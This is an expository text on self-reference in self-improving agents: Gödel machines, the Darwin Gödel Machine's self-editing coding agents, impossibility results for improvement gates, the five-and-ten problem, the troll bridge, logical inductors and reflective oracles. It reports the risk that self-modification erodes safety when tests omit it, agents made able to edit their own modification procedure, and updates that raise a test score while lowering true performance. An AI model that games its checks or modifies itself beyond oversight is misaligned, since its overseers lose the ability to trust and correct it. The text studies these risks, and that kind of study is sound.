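The utility of continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better program later. Schmidhuber therefore proves that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and its initial method of search. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes. The machine doesn't need to calculate the utility of making the change or of continuing to search, as long as it can prove which is greater.

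Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's formal system is consistent. A consistent system can still prove false statements, as F' shows, so in general the machine also needs axioms that describe utilities correctly. He acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove useful, and that one can construct environments in which it never finds a proof.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the Löbian obstacle. If the proposed new program is also a Gödel machine with the same axioms, the old one can't prove that those axioms are consistent. Other kinds of new program also raise a problem. To show that a change is an improvement, the machine has to compare it with carrying on as before. But it can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent, in which case it might later accept some other program because of a worthless proof, and that program might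 happen to be the best possible one. So the machine can't prove that the change is strictly better than carrying on.

### Testing changes instead

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. They therefore let agents edit their own code without proofs and tested the results on programming tasks.

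The experiment started with one simple agent and ran for 80 rounds. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the agents could change only their tools and ways of working. In each round, an agent picked from an archive proposed and made a change to its own code, and the new version was tested. The archive kept every version that could still edit code, not only the best one.

| Set of programming tasks | First agent solved | Best later agent solved |
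|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The changes included adding more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. They also raised the SWE-bench score of another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

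Tests show how an agent performs on the tasks they include. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the agents worse in that respect with each generation. They ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, monitored the changes, and reported no harmful behaviour. The agents also couldn't modify the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents makes the modification procedure editable too.

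High scores are also an imperfect guide to which agent to build on. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's performance on programming tasks and its potential for further self-improvement.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study the automated "gate" that accepts or rejects such changes. They prove that no program that always finishes can accept exactly the real improvements, using a candidate that contradicts the gate as K contradicted A. An easier task, finding one improvement on a list of proposals if there is one, is also impossible. Suppose the first proposal runs the search program on this very list, then behaves badly if the search chooses it and well otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of the current agent. If the search chooses the first proposal, it has chosen a bad one, and if it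 doesn't, it has missed the only improvement.

As with other verifiers, these theorems do not apply to a gate that is allowed to reject some good changes. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees hold if the gate judges each proposal by a score it can compute within a fixed time, and the list of proposals is finite. But this score may differ from what people care about, and they construct a series of updates in which every step raises the computed score and lowers the true one. For instance, each update might fix one task in the test and break two tasks outside it. After ten updates, the agent can do ten more of the tasks in the test but ten fewer tasks overall.

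*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a self-improving language model can't fully certify its successor, and aims only for approximate trust over a limited period.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also use proofs to choose between actions. In proof-based decision theory, an agent has its own source code and a description of its surroundings, and looks for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent does a, it gets u". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses provability in this way to model what another player would do if the agent made a certain move.

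Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Let σ be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The agent follows two steps:

1. Search all F-proofs of up to m symbols for a proof of σ.
2. If there is one, take the $5. Otherwise, take the $10.

If m is large enough, the agent takes the $5, even though σ seems to be false. Suppose there is a proof of σ within the limit. The agent then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of σ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. F can prove all this, so it proves that if σ has a proof within the limit, then σ holds. By Löb's theorem for limited proofs, F therefore proves σ within the limit if m is large enough, and the agent finds the proof.

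F hasn't proved anything false. The agent would have received $10 for the other note, but σ doesn't contradict this, since its second half is true only because the agent leaves that note on the table. Decision theorists call such a proof spurious. An agent that also looked for proofs of other payoffs might find a sensible one first, so whether it makes this mistake can depend on the order of its search.

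### The chicken rule

The chicken rule prevents this mistake by requiring the agent to do anything it proves it won't do. Our agent now first searches all F-proofs of up to k symbols, where k is somewhat larger than m. If it finds a proof that it never takes a certain note, it takes that note immediately.

If F is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof. Suppose F had a proof of at most k symbols that the agent never takes the $10. (The argument for the $5 is the same.)

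1. The extra step finds either this proof or, before it, a proof that the agent never takes the $5.
2. The agent takes the note that the proof says it never takes.
3. The run up to that point is finite, so by Σ1-completeness F proves that the agent takes that note.
4. F has then proved both a sentence and its negation, so F is inconsistent.

This is the same argument as for Z, except that taking a note replaces halting. If F is consistent, the agent never has to act on the rule, although the rule looks reckless.

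The rule also prevents the spurious proof. F can easily prove that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10. Together with σ, which says that it would get $0, this implies that the agent never takes the $10. So a proof of σ with up to m symbols would give a slightly longer proof that the agent never takes the $10. If k is large enough to cover the extra length, a consistent F has no such proof, so it has no proof of σ within the limit, and the agent takes the $10.

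As with Z_n, F has a proof of more than k symbols that the agent never takes the $5. If we removed the limit k, the agent would never get past the extra step, because it would search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Theorists sometimes avoid this by giving the agent an imaginary oracle that answers at once whether F proves a sentence. The argument then needs F to be sound, because F can no longer write out the agent's run.

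### The troll bridge

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma for an agent that finds a proof that it will take some action. If the agent accepts such proofs and acts accordingly, it is vulnerable to spurious ones, but if it is willing to act otherwise, it faces the troll bridge problem.

Suppose an agent gains 10 points by crossing a bridge and none by staying where it is. A troll will collapse the bridge, and the agent will lose 10 points, only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If F is consistent, the agent never acts on the chicken rule, so the bridge is safe.

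After checking the chicken rule, the agent searches, within some large limit, for a proof of the sentence "if the agent crosses, it loses 10 points". It stays if it finds one and crosses otherwise. Suppose there is such a proof. Then the agent could cross only by the chicken rule, in which case the troll makes the bridge collapse, so the sentence is true. F can prove that the sentence is true if it has such a proof, so by Löb's theorem for limited proofs, F proves the sentence itself. The agent finds the proof and stays.

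The agent gives up 10 points because of something that can't happen if F is consistent. The chicken rule stops the agent from proving that it won't cross, but to work out what crossing would lead to, the agent would need to know that it would cross for an ordinary reason. The rule therefore solves the five-and-ten problem but doesn't give agents a general way to work out what would happen if they took an action they won't take.

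### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent might assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it can't prove. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI defined logical inductors, programs that assign a probability to every sentence of F and revise these probabilities day by day as F proves more theorems. We can think of each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The prices must be such that no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

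If F is Σ1-sound, it proves neither "Z halts" nor "Z never halts", and the inductor's probability for "Z halts" approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If the probability approached 0, a trader could buy one share in "Z halts" when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on, and would end up with infinitely many shares for less than $1 in total. F never refutes "Z halts", so it never rules out that each share will pay $1. By definition, this is an unlimited possible profit at limited risk, which the inductor's prices don't allow. The same argument for shares in "Z never halts" shows that the probability of "Z halts" can't approach 1.

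So even in the limit, the inductor assigns some probability to a false statement. It does better on bounded questions. For any fixed number n, F proves that Z has not halted after n steps, so the probability the inductor assigns to that statement approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the inductor comes to assign high probability to the claim that F has no proof of a contradiction up to some very large length, long before anyone could check all the proofs up to that length.

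An inductor is only as reliable as the system it learns from. F' proves the false sentence "Z' halts", so an inductor that learns from F' assigns that sentence a probability that approaches 1.

Probabilities also change what an agent has to establish about its successor. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent that compares expected utilities and may be slightly wrong about what its future self will choose. If the error is always at most ε, no self-modification looks better than leaving the future self alone by more than ε. But this doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its design, which would require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

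### Oracles that answer at random

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, deal with self-reference by answering some questions at random. We can ask such an oracle whether a program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if it does, and no if the program outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer at random.

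A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

| Value of q | Probability of output 1 | What the oracle must answer | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| less than 1/2 | more than 1/2 | always yes, so q = 1 | no |
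| more than 1/2 | less than 1/2 | always no, so q = 0 | no |
| exactly 1/2 | exactly 1/2 | anything | yes |

The oracle therefore has to toss a fair coin, and the program can't prove it wrong. A fixed-point theorem shows that a single oracle can handle all programs this way. No program can replace the oracle, because such a program would solve a version of the consistent guessing problem, which no program can solve.

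With these oracles, agents can reason about themselves and about other agents that are as powerful as they are. But the procrastination paradox can return. Suppose each agent in an endless series asks the oracle whether the next one will report that the button gets pressed. If the answer is yes, the agent reports the same and waits. The oracle can answer yes every time without breaking its rules, because every agent does make that report, even though none of them ever presses the button.
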